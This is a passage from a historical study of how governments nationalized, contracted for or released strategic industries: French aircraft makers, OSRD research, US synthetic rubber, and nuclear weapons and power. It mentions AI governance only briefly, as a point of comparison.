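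### Did nationalization delay the surge or make it possible?

The argument was political at first. Business writers and conservative politicians blamed the poor output of 1937 on nationalization, high wages, the forty-hour week and a collapse of authority in the factories. Some state engineers repeated the charge at Riom, where the Vichy regime tried leaders of the Third Republic in 1942 for France's defeat.

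Chapman finds the evidence for this weak. Joseph Roos, an Air Ministry engineer with no particular sympathy for labour, studied productivity in 1937. In the one factory where he could make a direct comparison, hourly output per worker had fallen by 5% since 1935, and he did not think the problem fundamental. Chapman accepts that the reorganization disrupted work in 1937, as managers took inventories and reassigned staff. But he puts most of the blame on shortages of money and parts, and on factories that had not yet converted to mass production.

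He also gives nationalization some credit for the recovery. In September 1938 La Chambre put Albert Caquot, an engineer who had organized aircraft production in the First World War, in charge of all the national companies. Caquot made factories specialize instead of building whole aircraft. For the Morane 406 fighter, one plant made the tail, another the wings and a third the fuselage, and a fourth assembled them. A minister could have asked rival private owners to share work like this, but he would have had to bargain with each one.

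The engine makers are the best evidence against giving nationalization too much credit. They stayed mostly private, and Gnôme-et-Rhône and Hispano-Suiza also expanded when the orders came. Private companies received most of the money for enlarging and modernizing the industry after 1937. The record among airframe builders was mixed. The private companies Morane and Amiot were so slow that La Chambre threatened to cancel one's contract and requisitioned the other in August 1939, but the nationalized SNCASE also disappointed him. He later said that output depended on the director, whoever owned the firm.

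Another explanation is that output rose because the government restored employers' profits and authority. *State interference and rearmament in France* describes the recovery of profits in 1938 and 1939 as a concession the state made to win industrialists' cooperation. Prime Minister Daladier, whom Garraud considers the main architect of French rearmament, defeated a general strike in November 1938 and lengthened the working week. Longer hours must have helped, but the timing suggests they were not the main cause. The Morane fighters produced in large numbers in January 1939 depended on designs, tools and orders that predated the strike.

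Money seems to have mattered most. Nationalization probably delayed the airframe builders by some months in 1937 and saved them some months in 1939, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the delay or the saving was greater.

### From 1945 to partial privatization

The national companies outlasted the government that created them. Daladier broke the unions' power in the factories but kept the companies, and his officials refused to return Bréguet's Le Havre plant to him because other owners might then ask for theirs. Private arms makers also came under closer supervision. The *Decree-Law of April 18, 1939, on Weapons of War, Firearms and Ammunition* (1939) made the defence minister responsible for coordinating state control over the manufacture and trade of arms.

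During the German occupation, most employers in the industry worked for Germany. In 1945, amid a wider wave of nationalizations, the French state took over Gnôme-et-Rhône, which Cot had been unable to afford, and made it the core of a new engine company, SNECMA. Bloch, who had changed his name to Dassault, rebuilt a private company that became the country's leading maker of fighters. In 1971, 35 years after the Popular Front's law, the Communist group in the Senate still proposed nationalizing the arms industries (Guyot, Boucheny and colleagues, *Proposition de loi tendant à la nationalisation des industries d'armement*).

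The airframe companies merged until a single state-owned group, Aérospatiale, remained in 1970. The government began to privatise it in 1999, when Aérospatiale merged with the private Matra group's defence business and sold shares to the public. A year later the combined firm joined German and Spanish companies in what is now Airbus. The government started selling shares in SNECMA in 2004, and the company became part of Safran. The state kept a minority stake in both Airbus and Safran. It still owned most of the airframe industry 25 years after the 1936 law, and private investors did not regain a majority for more than 60 years.

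### Junkers, Short Brothers and British Aerospace

Germany had already used much cruder means to take over an aircraft maker. Hugo Junkers owned an airframe company and an engine company in Dessau and did not want to give them to the new Nazi government. In 1933 officials threatened to prosecute him for treason until he signed over his patents and then, in October, 51% of the shares in both companies. They banned him from Dessau, and after he died in 1935 his widow sold the remaining shares to the state. Heinkel and Messerschmitt cooperated with the regime and kept their firms. Resistance had the opposite result in France, where Latécoère refused the state and stayed private.

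Britain mostly left its aircraft makers in private hands during the Second World War, as did the United States, which relied on contracts and government-financed plants. Short Brothers, which made the Stirling heavy bomber, was an exception. In March 1943 Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, used emergency powers to acquire its shares because he considered the firm badly managed. The company stayed under state control after the war, until the government sold it to Bombardier of Canada in 1989.

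A Labour government created British Aerospace in peacetime, in 1977, by nationalizing and merging the British Aircraft Corporation, two Hawker Siddeley companies and Scottish Aviation. Labour argued that an industry so dependent on public money should be publicly owned, and it wanted to reorganize the firms, as Pierre Cot had in France. Some former owners complained about their compensation to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in 1986. By then Margaret Thatcher's government had sold the company, with just over half of the shares going in 1981 and the rest in 1985. The government kept one special share that let it block foreign control.

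## American research contracts and synthetic rubber, 1940 to 1955

To arm for the Second World War, the American government bought research through contracts that left laboratories with the universities and firms that ran them. When it needed factories that no firm would risk building, it paid for them, kept ownership and hired private companies to operate them. It came to own almost the whole synthetic rubber industry this way, and kept it for ten years after the war. Unlike France, it did not nationalize its aircraft makers, nor did it force out their owners, as Germany did with Junkers.

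### Vannevar Bush's research agency

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, a group of scientists led by Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put civilian researchers to work on new weapons. Bush was an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. His allies included the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Frank Jewett, head of AT&T's Bell Labs. Roosevelt approved their one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee. A year later he absorbed it into a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering and medical research.

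At its first meeting, the committee decided to pay outsiders for research instead of doing it in-house. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this radical because the federal government had funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture.

A project usually began in one of the agency's specialist sections, where civilian scientists and military officers worked out what they needed and who could supply it. The committee voted on proposals each week, and Bush made the final decision. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own methods. OSRD paid its costs and also its overheads, which was new at the time. Contracts were short, often six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Most contractors started work on a letter of intent,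 weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

The contracts' short terms gave OSRD considerable power over people it did not employ, since it could end a line of research by declining to renew. But the universities and firms kept their staff and buildings, so this counts as direction by contract on the scale of control.

Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third, and passed $536 million by mid-1946. Officials chose contractors for speed and quality and cared little about distributing the money widely. Ten states received about 94% of the spending on weapons research.

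| Contractor | OSRD obligations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| California Institute of Technology | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard University | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Columbia University | $27.1 million | 5.9% |
| Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
| General Electric | $7.6 million | 1.6% |
| RCA | $6.0 million | 1.3% |

The ten largest university contractors received 61.5% of the contract money, compared with 12.5% for the ten largest firms. Most of this research was therefore done by institutions that had no shareholders to expropriate. Companies had more at stake in the patents and the production orders that followed.

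### The long form and the short form

The committee's first contracts let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent. Several companies refused to sign. The government was asking them to lend their best researchers at cost, often for work close to their own business, and they feared it might then license the results to their competitors and not to them.

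After long negotiations, the committee offered a new clause, called the "long form" because of its length. It gave the contractor the first right to patent its inventions and gave the government a free, irrevocable licence to use them for national defence. The negotiators had wanted a licence for all government purposes but could not get it. If a contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could file instead, and the contractor received a free licence.

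The original "short form" remained in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as at the big university laboratories. The short form also covered medical research, where patenting was unpopular anyway.

Research on atomic fission began under the long form contract. When it became clear that the work might produce a bomb, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the patents for the government. Every contractor agreed to switch to the short form, in effect retroactively. OSRD handed the project to the Army in May 1943. This was probably the closest OSRD came to a takeover, though it involved patent rights rather than laboratories and the contractors consented.

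Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that the long form turned publicly funded inventions into private property. He wanted public ownership of such patents to be the peacetime rule, but the Defense Department, which came to dominate federal research spending, adopted the opposite policy. By 1961, according to the Senate's *Preliminary Report re Patent Practices of the Dept of Defense* (1961), the department normally took only a free licence for government use and left exclusive commercial rights with its contractors.

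### Radar and penicillin

OSRD's largest programme was radar. In autumn 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which made microwave radar practical. OSRD chose MIT as the site of a new Radiation Laboratory, and research began there on 10 November, several months before the contract was final. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff. The short form covered 86% of the money in OSRD's radar contracts, so the government had first claim on most of the resulting patents.

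Manufacturing stayed with private industry. General Electric, Westinghouse, Western Electric and RCA, the company the Navy had helped create in 1919, mass-produced the radar sets. They typically sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare the drawings before setting up production. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar, about 19 times what OSRD spent on its radar contracts.

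The government had less control over penicillin. Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford had purified the drug but could not make enough to test on people, and in 1941 he came to the United States for help. OSRD's medical committee worked to persuade four reluctant firms, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, to produce it from mould. The firms used their own money at first. OSRD passed information between them, obtained antitrust waivers and organized the clinical trials. Later the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, recruited 20 firms and gave them equipment, expertise and some funding. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, and the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

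OSRD also backed attempts to synthesize the penicillin molecule. For this work it gave firms contracts without funding, mainly so that they would exchange information, and reserved the right to make them license their patents to one another at a reasonable royalty. The chemists did not succeed in time. The prospect of their success may have made some firms slower to invest in plants for producing penicillin from mould, which a breakthrough would have made worthless.

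### Long-run effects of the contracts

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, tested whether this burst of spending had a lasting effect. They collected the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts, identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded, and matched these to all American patents. They then divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, and calculated OSRD's share of the patents filed in each cluster between 1941 and 1948. Their main equation, slightly simplified, relates this share to patenting in every year from 1930 to 1970:

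ln(patents in cluster *c* in year *t*) = β*ₜ* × ln(OSRD share in *c*) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and technologies, and the year effect removes nationwide changes from year to year. The coefficient β*ₜ* then measures how much more a heavily funded cluster had grown by year *t* than a lightly funded one.

Before 1940, patenting followed similar trends in the clusters that would receive heavy OSRD funding and those that would receive none. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, communications patents grew almost thirtyfold during the war, returned to their prewar level,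 and by 1965 were at more than ten times that level.

Little of this growth came from OSRD's contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. Continued government funding does not explain it either, since the results hold when Gross and Sampat control for that funding. They conclude that the wartime work attracted other firms and inventors, who in turn attracted more.

Almost all the effect came from counties that were already in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. The method can't separate new invention from invention that moved, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of other places. To look for a national gain, Gross and Sampat compared patent offices across countries. In the technologies OSRD funded most heavily, patenting after the war grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. This suggests a national gain, but the war had also damaged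 the British and French economies far more than the American one.

*The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011) describes Bush's disappointment at the partnership's uncontrolled expansion and the failure of civilian oversight. It attributes both to the same methods that had let him mobilize so quickly.

### The loss of Asian rubber

Contracts worked for radar because the country already had physicists and electrical manufacturers, but it had almost no synthetic rubber industry. According to American Affairs, more than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, and a tank required a ton of rubber and a battleship 75 tons. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all the supply. Field argues in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that the shortage reduced both industrial productivity and military strength, and that the risk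 had been widely foreseen.

In *Synthetic Rubber*, a critical study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) describes how Standard Oil of New Jersey offered its knowledge of synthetic rubber to the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939. Standard neither made nor used rubber, but it had shared research with the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben since the late 1920s. The Germans had developed Buna S, a rubber made from butadiene and styrene that was good enough for tyres. When war broke out in Europe, the two companies divided their joint patents, and Standard received the rights for the United States and the British and French empires.

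Standard planned to build the new industry itself. It would keep control of a cooperative company with a 51% share and offer the rest to tyre makers. It suspected that the tyre makers wanted synthetic rubber mainly as leverage to hold down the price of natural rubber.

The American government built the synthetic rubber industry. In June 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's lending agency, set up the Rubber Reserve Company to stockpile natural rubber. In May 1941, according to Hucks (1947), who was an official of the programme, Rubber Reserve contracted with the four major rubber companies for plants able to make 40,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. In the first half of 1942 it raised the planned capacity to 805,000 tons a year, mostly for Buna S, a type of synthetic rubber that the government renamed GR-S.

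No company had all the patents and know-how for an industry of this size. According to PSLC, a polymer-science teaching site, an agreement between Standard and the rubber companies gave the patents and process rights to Rubber Reserve and required the companies to share technical information. Standard was in a poor position to refuse. In March 1942 it settled an antitrust case over its dealings with I.G. Farben by agreeing to release its synthetic rubber patents without royalties for the rest of the war.

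### The Baruch committee

By the summer of 1942 the programme was in trouble. Rubber plants were competing with other war projects for steel and equipment. Solo notes that butyl, a special rubber used in inner tubes, required the same ingredient as high-octane aviation fuel, so producing it could reduce the supply of fuel for aircraft. Farm-state politicians wanted to make butadiene from grain alcohol instead of petroleum.

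Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch to investigate with James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of MIT, who were both also leaders of OSRD. In September their Rubber Survey Committee called for guaranteed supplies of construction materials and a single rubber administrator. It also recommended new plants to produce 100 million gallons of alcohol a year, on sites near the grain states with access to water transport. The farm lobby's case proved sound in the short run, because plants using alcohol supplied more than three-quarters of the butadiene for GR-S in 1943.

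### State-owned plants and private operators

The Defense Plant Corporation, another subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, owned most of the new rubber plants, and contractors operated them. Rubber companies ran the factories that made the finished rubber, and oil and chemical companies ran those that supplied the ingredients. At Institute, West Virginia, for example, Union Carbide built and operated the government's butadiene plant.

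The government used the same arrangement in many other industries. From August 1940 the Defense Plant Corporation financed factories for aircraft, engines, aluminium, magnesium and many other products, at a cost of about $7 billion, or some 13 times OSRD's spending. It owned the plants and leased each one to a manufacturer, often with an option to buy after the war. Leasing gave the government the capacity it needed without taking over the companies. It also spared manufacturers, who expected their military orders to end with the war, the risk of owning factories that nobody needed.

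The US government mostly created the synthetic rubber industry rather than taking it over. Hardly any American production existed in 1941, and no owner lost a working factory. Standard Oil, however, lost wartime control over patents it had paid for and the chance to own the industry that would use them.

| Date | What the figure measures | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Output | 230 |
| First half of 1942 | Planned capacity | 805,000 |
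| 1943 | Planned capacity, 30% complete | 850,000 |
| 1945 | Output | over 1 million |
| January 1950 | Output of GR-S only | 217,000 |
| January 1952 | Output of GR-S only | 770,000 |

The output figures for 1941 and 1945 come from American Affairs. The 1945 figure looks high compared with the 850,000 tons of capacity that William Jeffers, the rubber director, was aiming for when Time reported on his progress, though a plant can exceed its rated capacity.

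Estimates of the cost differ even more. American Affairs puts the cost of the programme's 51 plants at about a third of the Manhattan Project's, which would be roughly $700 million. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, claims that the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb, or about $2 billion. The larger figure may include the cost of running the plants and buying raw materials.

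### Why the state kept the plants until 1955

Natural rubber was available again after the war, but another war in Asia could have cut it off. In the Rubber Act of 1948, the U.S. Congress called for a "technologically advanced and rapidly expandible" industry, large enough to meet the country's essential needs in an emergency. The act also declared that a free, competitive industry would best serve national security and that government ownership should end. Congress wanted to sell the government's plants only if the country would keep that capacity.

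The Korean War gave the government a practical reason to wait. Demand was already rising in the spring of 1950, and after the invasion of South Korea the government restarted all its idle plants. By January 1952, GR-S output was three and a half times its rate two years earlier, according to a presidential statement in the Truman Library (1952). Congress amended the 1948 act in 1950, 1952 and 1953, and the act stayed in force until 1 May 1955.

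The Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act of August 1953 assigned the sale of the plants to a temporary commission. Under the act's provisions in the U.S. Code (2014), the commission was to negotiate sales and report its recommendations to Congress, which could block the sales. The act also restricted what commission members and employees could do after they left. Unsold plants went to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, and the net proceeds of the sales went to the Treasury.

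The commission sent Congress its recommendations in January 1955, and the main sales went ahead that spring. The buyers included firms that had already operated the plants, such as Goodyear, which bought two. The plant in West Virginia took longer to sell, and Congress passed a separate act for it in August 1955. B. F. Goodrich bought it and, according to Woomer's *Synthetic Rubber* (2024), restarted it as Goodrich-Gulf.

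The state retained some claim through a national-security clause in the sale contracts, and the White House's *Executive Order 10678* kept that clause in force after the commission had closed. But ownership had passed to private companies, so synthetic rubber would be classed as private in a count taken 25 years after 1941.

### Did sharing patents slow innovation?

Solo considered the programme a wasteful tug of war, whereas the Rubber Reserve Company's own reports praised the cooperation between government and industry. Part of the dispute concerns patents. A company that had to share every improvement with its competitors gained little by inventing one, and because it operated a state-owned plant, it did not bear the full losses from falling behind. On this view, the system was good at expanding production of a known product but bad at developing a better one.

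The record after 1945 partly supports this argument. Goodrich-Gulf and Firestone, working outside the shared programme, announced synthetic versions of natural rubber in the mid-1950s, just as the government was leaving the industry. But the programme had its own success in the late 1940s with "cold" rubber, which drew considerably on German chemistry. This form of GR-S was made at low temperature and lasted longer in tyre treads.

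Defenders of the programme can also reply that it aimed to produce one adequate rubber as fast as possible. This argument seems decisive for the war years, because patent disputes had already held back the vacuum tube, and a similar dispute over Buna S in 1942 could have left the army without tyres. It is much weaker for the decade after the war, when speed mattered less and the companies had good reason to save their best ideas for an industry they expected to own.

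## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a state originating a strategic technology. The American government paid for it, owned the plants that made it and, after the war, banned private ownership of most of the technology. Over the next half-century it opened civilian nuclear power to private companies in stages, but kept the weapons. Other countries that built power reactors in the same decades chose different owners for them.

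### The Manhattan Project

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, date the start of the American bomb project to October 1941, when Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was still managing the research through contracts. OSRD was not equipped to build huge factories, so in the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build them. General Leslie Groves took command in September and answered to a committee of Bush, a general and an admiral.

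The Army owned the sites and plants and hired firms and universities to run most of them, as the government also did with synthetic rubber. The hardest job was producing the explosive material. This could be done by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

| Site | Work | Main operator |
|---|---|---|
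| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (K-25 plant) | Enriching uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers | Union Carbide |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Y-12 plant) | Enriching uranium with electromagnets | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California |

DuPont took the work reluctantly. Americans had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. It accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave up any claim to patents and left Hanford in 1946, when General Electric replaced it.

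The project cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that this was about 0.3% of American GDP from 1943 to 1945. It was about three and a half times OSRD's total spending. Oak Ridge received more than 60% of the money and Hanford about a fifth, while Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, received about 4%.

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of whom knew only their own task. Congress approved the money, but few members knew what it was for. The office of General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, also filed secret patent applications on its inventions so that nobody else could claim them.

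The Manhattan Project at first relied on uranium ore that a Belgian company had shipped from the Congo to New York for safety. In 1944 the American and British governments set up a joint trust to buy supplies elsewhere. Canada went further that year and expropriated Eldorado, the private company that mined and refined its uranium. This was a true state takeover on security grounds, though of a supplier and not of the bomb project itself. In the United States, the several thousand people whom the Army forced off their land at Oak Ridge and Hanford lost the most property.

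### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The War Department drafted the first bill for peacetime control, which would have let serving officers run the new agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge, and President Truman signed an amended version, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on 1 August. The Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly with a few carefully defined exceptions.

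| Section | Main rule | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Organization | Five commissioners, who may hold no other job, run the programme | The War and Navy departments can appeal to the president |
| 4. Production | The commission owns every plant that makes fissionable material | Others may own research facilities too small to supply a bomb; contractors may run the commission's plants |
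| 5. Materials | The commission owns all fissionable material | It must compensate previous owners, and may distribute material for research and medicine |
| 6. Weapons | Nobody may make or own atomic weapons without the commission's authority | The president must approve weapons production every year and may order deliveries to the armed forces |
| 7. Use | Any other use of atomic energy requires a licence | Research and medical equipment need none |
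| 10. Secrecy | Information on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power is secret | The commission may release what it judges safe to publish |
| 11. Patents | Nobody can hold a patent on an invention useful only for weapons or fissionable material | Owners of existing patents receive compensation |

Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 indirectly ruled out private nuclear power. It forbade the Atomic Energy Commission to license any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, and every uranium-fuelled reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A company therefore could not own a working nuclear power station, even if it agreed to every safety condition. For other uses, the commission had to send Congress a report on the social, economic and international effects and then wait 90 days before issuing a licence. It also had to refuse or restrict licences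 that might create a private monopoly.

The act's secrecy rule was unusually broad. It defined "restricted data" by subject, regardless of who had discovered it, so a physicist working at home with her own money could in principle have been creating state secrets. Lawyers therefore came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who revealed restricted data with intent to injure the United States faced up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death.

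The act also stopped the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Britain had paused its wartime programme and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. Cut off from the results, it decided in January 1947 to build a bomb by itself.

The patent section took property from private owners. Before the war, Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had patented their method of slowing neutrons, which reactors depend on. The U.S. government paid them $300,000 for it in 1953.

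Civilian control was more limited than the campaign for it suggests. The head of the commission's military division had to be a member of the armed forces, and a liaison committee from the War and Navy departments had a right to know about all the commission's military work. When the commission took over the Manhattan District's property in January 1947, it kept the contractors. The programme stayed at the second level of the scale of control, state ownership with contractor operation, and only the agency in charge changed.

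### Why the monopoly won so easily

In 1919 Congress refused the Navy a peacetime monopoly on radio, and the Marconi company led the opposition. In 1946, by contrast, no company owned a reactor, an enrichment plant or a bomb factory. The firms that knew the most were government contractors working for fees, and one of them, DuPont, wanted to leave. Zaidi and Dafoe list state funding and control of nuclear technology in its first decades as a difference from AI.

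The act's limits support this explanation. Uranium mines already had private owners, and Congress let them keep the mines. It required a licence only once ore had left the ground, reserved the uranium under public land for the government, and allowed the commission to requisition supplies if it paid for them. A bomb needs ore as much as it needs an enrichment plant, so military importance can't explain why Congress treated the two differently. The bill also met resistance over patents, the other area where private interests already existed. Business groups attacked the patent section, and the House voted to weaken it before negotiators from both chambers restored most of it.

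Fear of the bomb still mattered, because Congress would hardly have wanted a monopoly without it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, who had led the rubber inquiry four years earlier, presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks with the Soviet Union would probably have failed in any case, but the plan shows how far officials were prepared to go. The 1946 act even provided that a future international agreement would override it. Private ownership had few advocates while Washington was debating whether any nation should control the technology alone.

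### The release of civilian nuclear power

By the early 1950s some companies wanted a share of the nuclear power industry. Electric utilities and manufacturers had studied reactors with the Atomic Energy Commission's permission. Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed his Atoms for Peace programme to spread civilian nuclear technology abroad. In August 1954 the U.S. Congress replaced the earlier law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed private companies to own reactors under licence and to patent civilian inventions, although for some years the commission could make them share important patents. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies.

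This change appears in American law as an exception to the old monopoly. The U.S. Code (2010) still makes the government "the exclusive owner of all production facilities", except for small research facilities, licensed facilities and those owned by a corporation later created to enrich uranium.

Private nuclear power needed more than legal permission to get started. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The commission paid for and owned the reactor, Westinghouse designed it, and a private utility owned the turbines. Congress had come close to making nuclear power a state industry in 1956, when a bill for a programme of federally owned power reactors passed the Senate but narrowly failed in the House. The bill's supporters feared that private firms would move too slowly and that the United States would fall behind.

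Insurance was the next obstacle. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Reactor makers warned that they might withdraw. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Without it, a licence would have been worth little, because no large company would risk its survival on a single reactor. Congress has since renewed the system several times, and payments from operators have gradually replaced the government's share.

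In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel as well, and it required utilities to own their fuel from 1973. The state could give up ownership and keep control because reactor operators still needed a licence to hold enriched uranium and had to account for it to inspectors. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that effective control of a technology usually focuses on physical assets, and nuclear fuel suits this approach because it is scarce and measurable.

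Enrichment stayed with the government much longer. Congress moved the commercial business to a state-owned United States Enrichment Corporation, which began work in 1993. The government sold all its shares in July 1998 for about $1.4 billion. The corporation leased its plants from the Department of Energy, so the government was selling a business more than factories. The corporation stopped enriching uranium at its last plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Commercial enrichment in the United States then depended mainly on a plant in New Mexico belonging to Urenco, whose owners include the British and Dutch governments.

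### Weapons stayed with the state

None of these laws allowed a company to own a nuclear weapon. The US government still owns its warheads and the laboratories that design them, but contractors run the laboratories. AT&T managed one of them, Sandia, without profit from 1949 to 1993, and the Justice Department twice sued the company for monopoly during that period. Private companies also build the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads.

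Britain has changed who runs its Atomic Weapons Establishment without giving up ownership. The government managed it until 1993, and private managers then ran it until 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took back direct responsibility. No nuclear-armed state has transferred its warheads to private owners. Nuclear weapons are therefore a clear example of a technology that states created and never released, but a forecaster looking at electricity could cite the same technology as an example of release.

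### Who owned the power reactors

Countries that used similar physics, and sometimes the same reactor designs, chose quite different owners.

| Country | Early power reactors | Original ownership | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Marcoule (1956), Chinon (1963) | State: the atomic energy agency, then the utility EDF | Minority of EDF's shares sold in 2005; state bought them back by 2023 |
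| Britain | Calder Hall (1956), Berkeley and Bradwell (1962) | State: the atomic energy agency, then the national electricity board | Newer stations privatized in 1996; rescue from 2002; sale to EDF in 2009 |
| West Germany | Kahl (1961), Gundremmingen (1966) | Utilities with both public and private shareholders | Law closed the last reactors in 2023 |
| Japan | Tokai (1966), Mihama and Tsuruga (1970) | Private utilities, with a state minority in the company that built Tokai and Tsuruga | State took control of the utility TEPCO in 2012 |
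| Sweden | Oskarshamn (1972), Ringhals (1975) | Mixed: one consortium of private and municipal utilities, one state utility | Both kinds of owner remain |
| United States | Shippingport (1957), Dresden (1960) | First the federal government, then mostly private utilities | Mostly private, with some public utilities |

British Energy passed from the state to private investors and came back under state influence within a decade. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to sell the nuclear stations with the rest of the electricity industry in 1989, but withdrew them when the cost of closing them and dealing with their waste became clear. In 1996 its successor sold eight of the newer stations as British Energy for about £1.4 billion, less than it had cost to build the newest of them, Sizewell B. The state kept the oldest stations because nobody would have bought them.

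Wholesale electricity prices then fell, and in September 2002 British Energy asked for help. The government wanted to avoid a bankruptcy that might have left it responsible for eight nuclear stations, so it lent the company up to £650 million and later took on much of the cost of the company's waste. Under a rescue completed in January 2005, creditors received most of the shares and the former shareholders kept only 2.5%. A government-backed fund gained the right to 65% of the company's spare cash, a right it could convert into shares. In 2009 EDF, which the French state controlled, bought the company for £12.5 billion and so came to own most of Britain's working reactors.

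The renationalization of EDF should not count as a takeover in a list of base rates, because the French state had always controlled the company. The government sold some of its shares in 2005 but never held less than about 84% up to 2022. That year, corrosion problems shut many of EDF's reactors, the government made the company sell power at low prices to limit household bills, and its debt grew. The state offered about €9.7 billion for the shares and other securities it did not own, and completed the purchase in June 2023. Full ownership made it easier to finance new reactors without answering to other shareholders.

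TEPCO is the better example of a takeover. The company could not pay the costs of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In 2012 the Japanese government put in one trillion yen and acquired a majority of the voting rights.

### Weapons, electricity or finance?

A weapons programme is a plausible reason for state ownership, but it explains ownership of the first reactors in Britain and France better than ownership of the dozens that followed. Calder Hall and Marcoule made plutonium for bombs as well as electricity, and no British or French government would have let a private company own them. West Germany renounced nuclear weapons in 1954, Japan did not seek them, and neither reserved its power reactors for the state. But the United States had the largest weapons programme in the West and mostly private reactors. Sweden worked towards a bomb until the 1960s and ended up with both state and private owners.

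In all six cases, ownership of the existing electricity system predicts ownership of the nuclear plants. France nationalized most of its electricity in 1946 and Britain did so in 1948, years before either had a power reactor. Japan had nine private regional utilities, Germany's utilities had both public and private shareholders, and Sweden had a state utility alongside private and municipal ones. In each country, the companies that owned ordinary power stations went on to own the nuclear ones.

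The United States offers a test within one country, because its public and private reactors shared the same military background. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up in the 1930s, was already generating electricity before nuclear power. It came to own several large reactors, while most of its neighbours' reactors were private. The telephone followed a similar pattern in Britain, where the Post Office already owned the telegraph and so had a reason to control the new service.

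Six countries are too few to settle the question, and politics determined who owned their electricity systems. France and Britain nationalized many industries after the war for reasons that had little to do with nuclear power. Still, the order of events shows that these governments did not take over their electricity systems to control reactors.

Financial need best explains the later changes, even where ministers also talked about energy security. A reactor takes years to build, earns nothing until it starts running and incurs costs long after it closes. Governments have had to limit liability in the United States, rescue British Energy, take control of TEPCO and buy out EDF's minority shareholders. In 2025 the British government also became the largest shareholder in a new station, Sizewell C, with 44.9%.

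A state can shut down an industry even under licensed private ownership, which ranks low on the scale of control. Germany ended nuclear power by setting closing dates for its reactors in law, and in 2021 it agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### The Westinghouse agreement of 2025

Westinghouse designed the Shippingport reactor and remains the main American designer of large reactors. State-owned British Nuclear Fuels bought its nuclear business in 1999, and Toshiba of Japan bought it in 2006. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after cost overruns on new American reactors. Since November 2023, the investment group Brookfield has owned 51% of it and the uranium company Cameco 49%. Cameco is itself a former state company. It absorbed Eldorado, the firm that Canada had expropriated in 1944, and the state began selling its shares in Cameco in 1991.

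In October 2025 Westinghouse's two owners signed a binding term sheet with the US Department of Commerce. As Cameco described it, the government would arrange finance and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States. In return it would receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse paid out to its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. This right takes effect only once the government has made a final investment decision and signed definitive agreements for reactors worth the full $80 billion.

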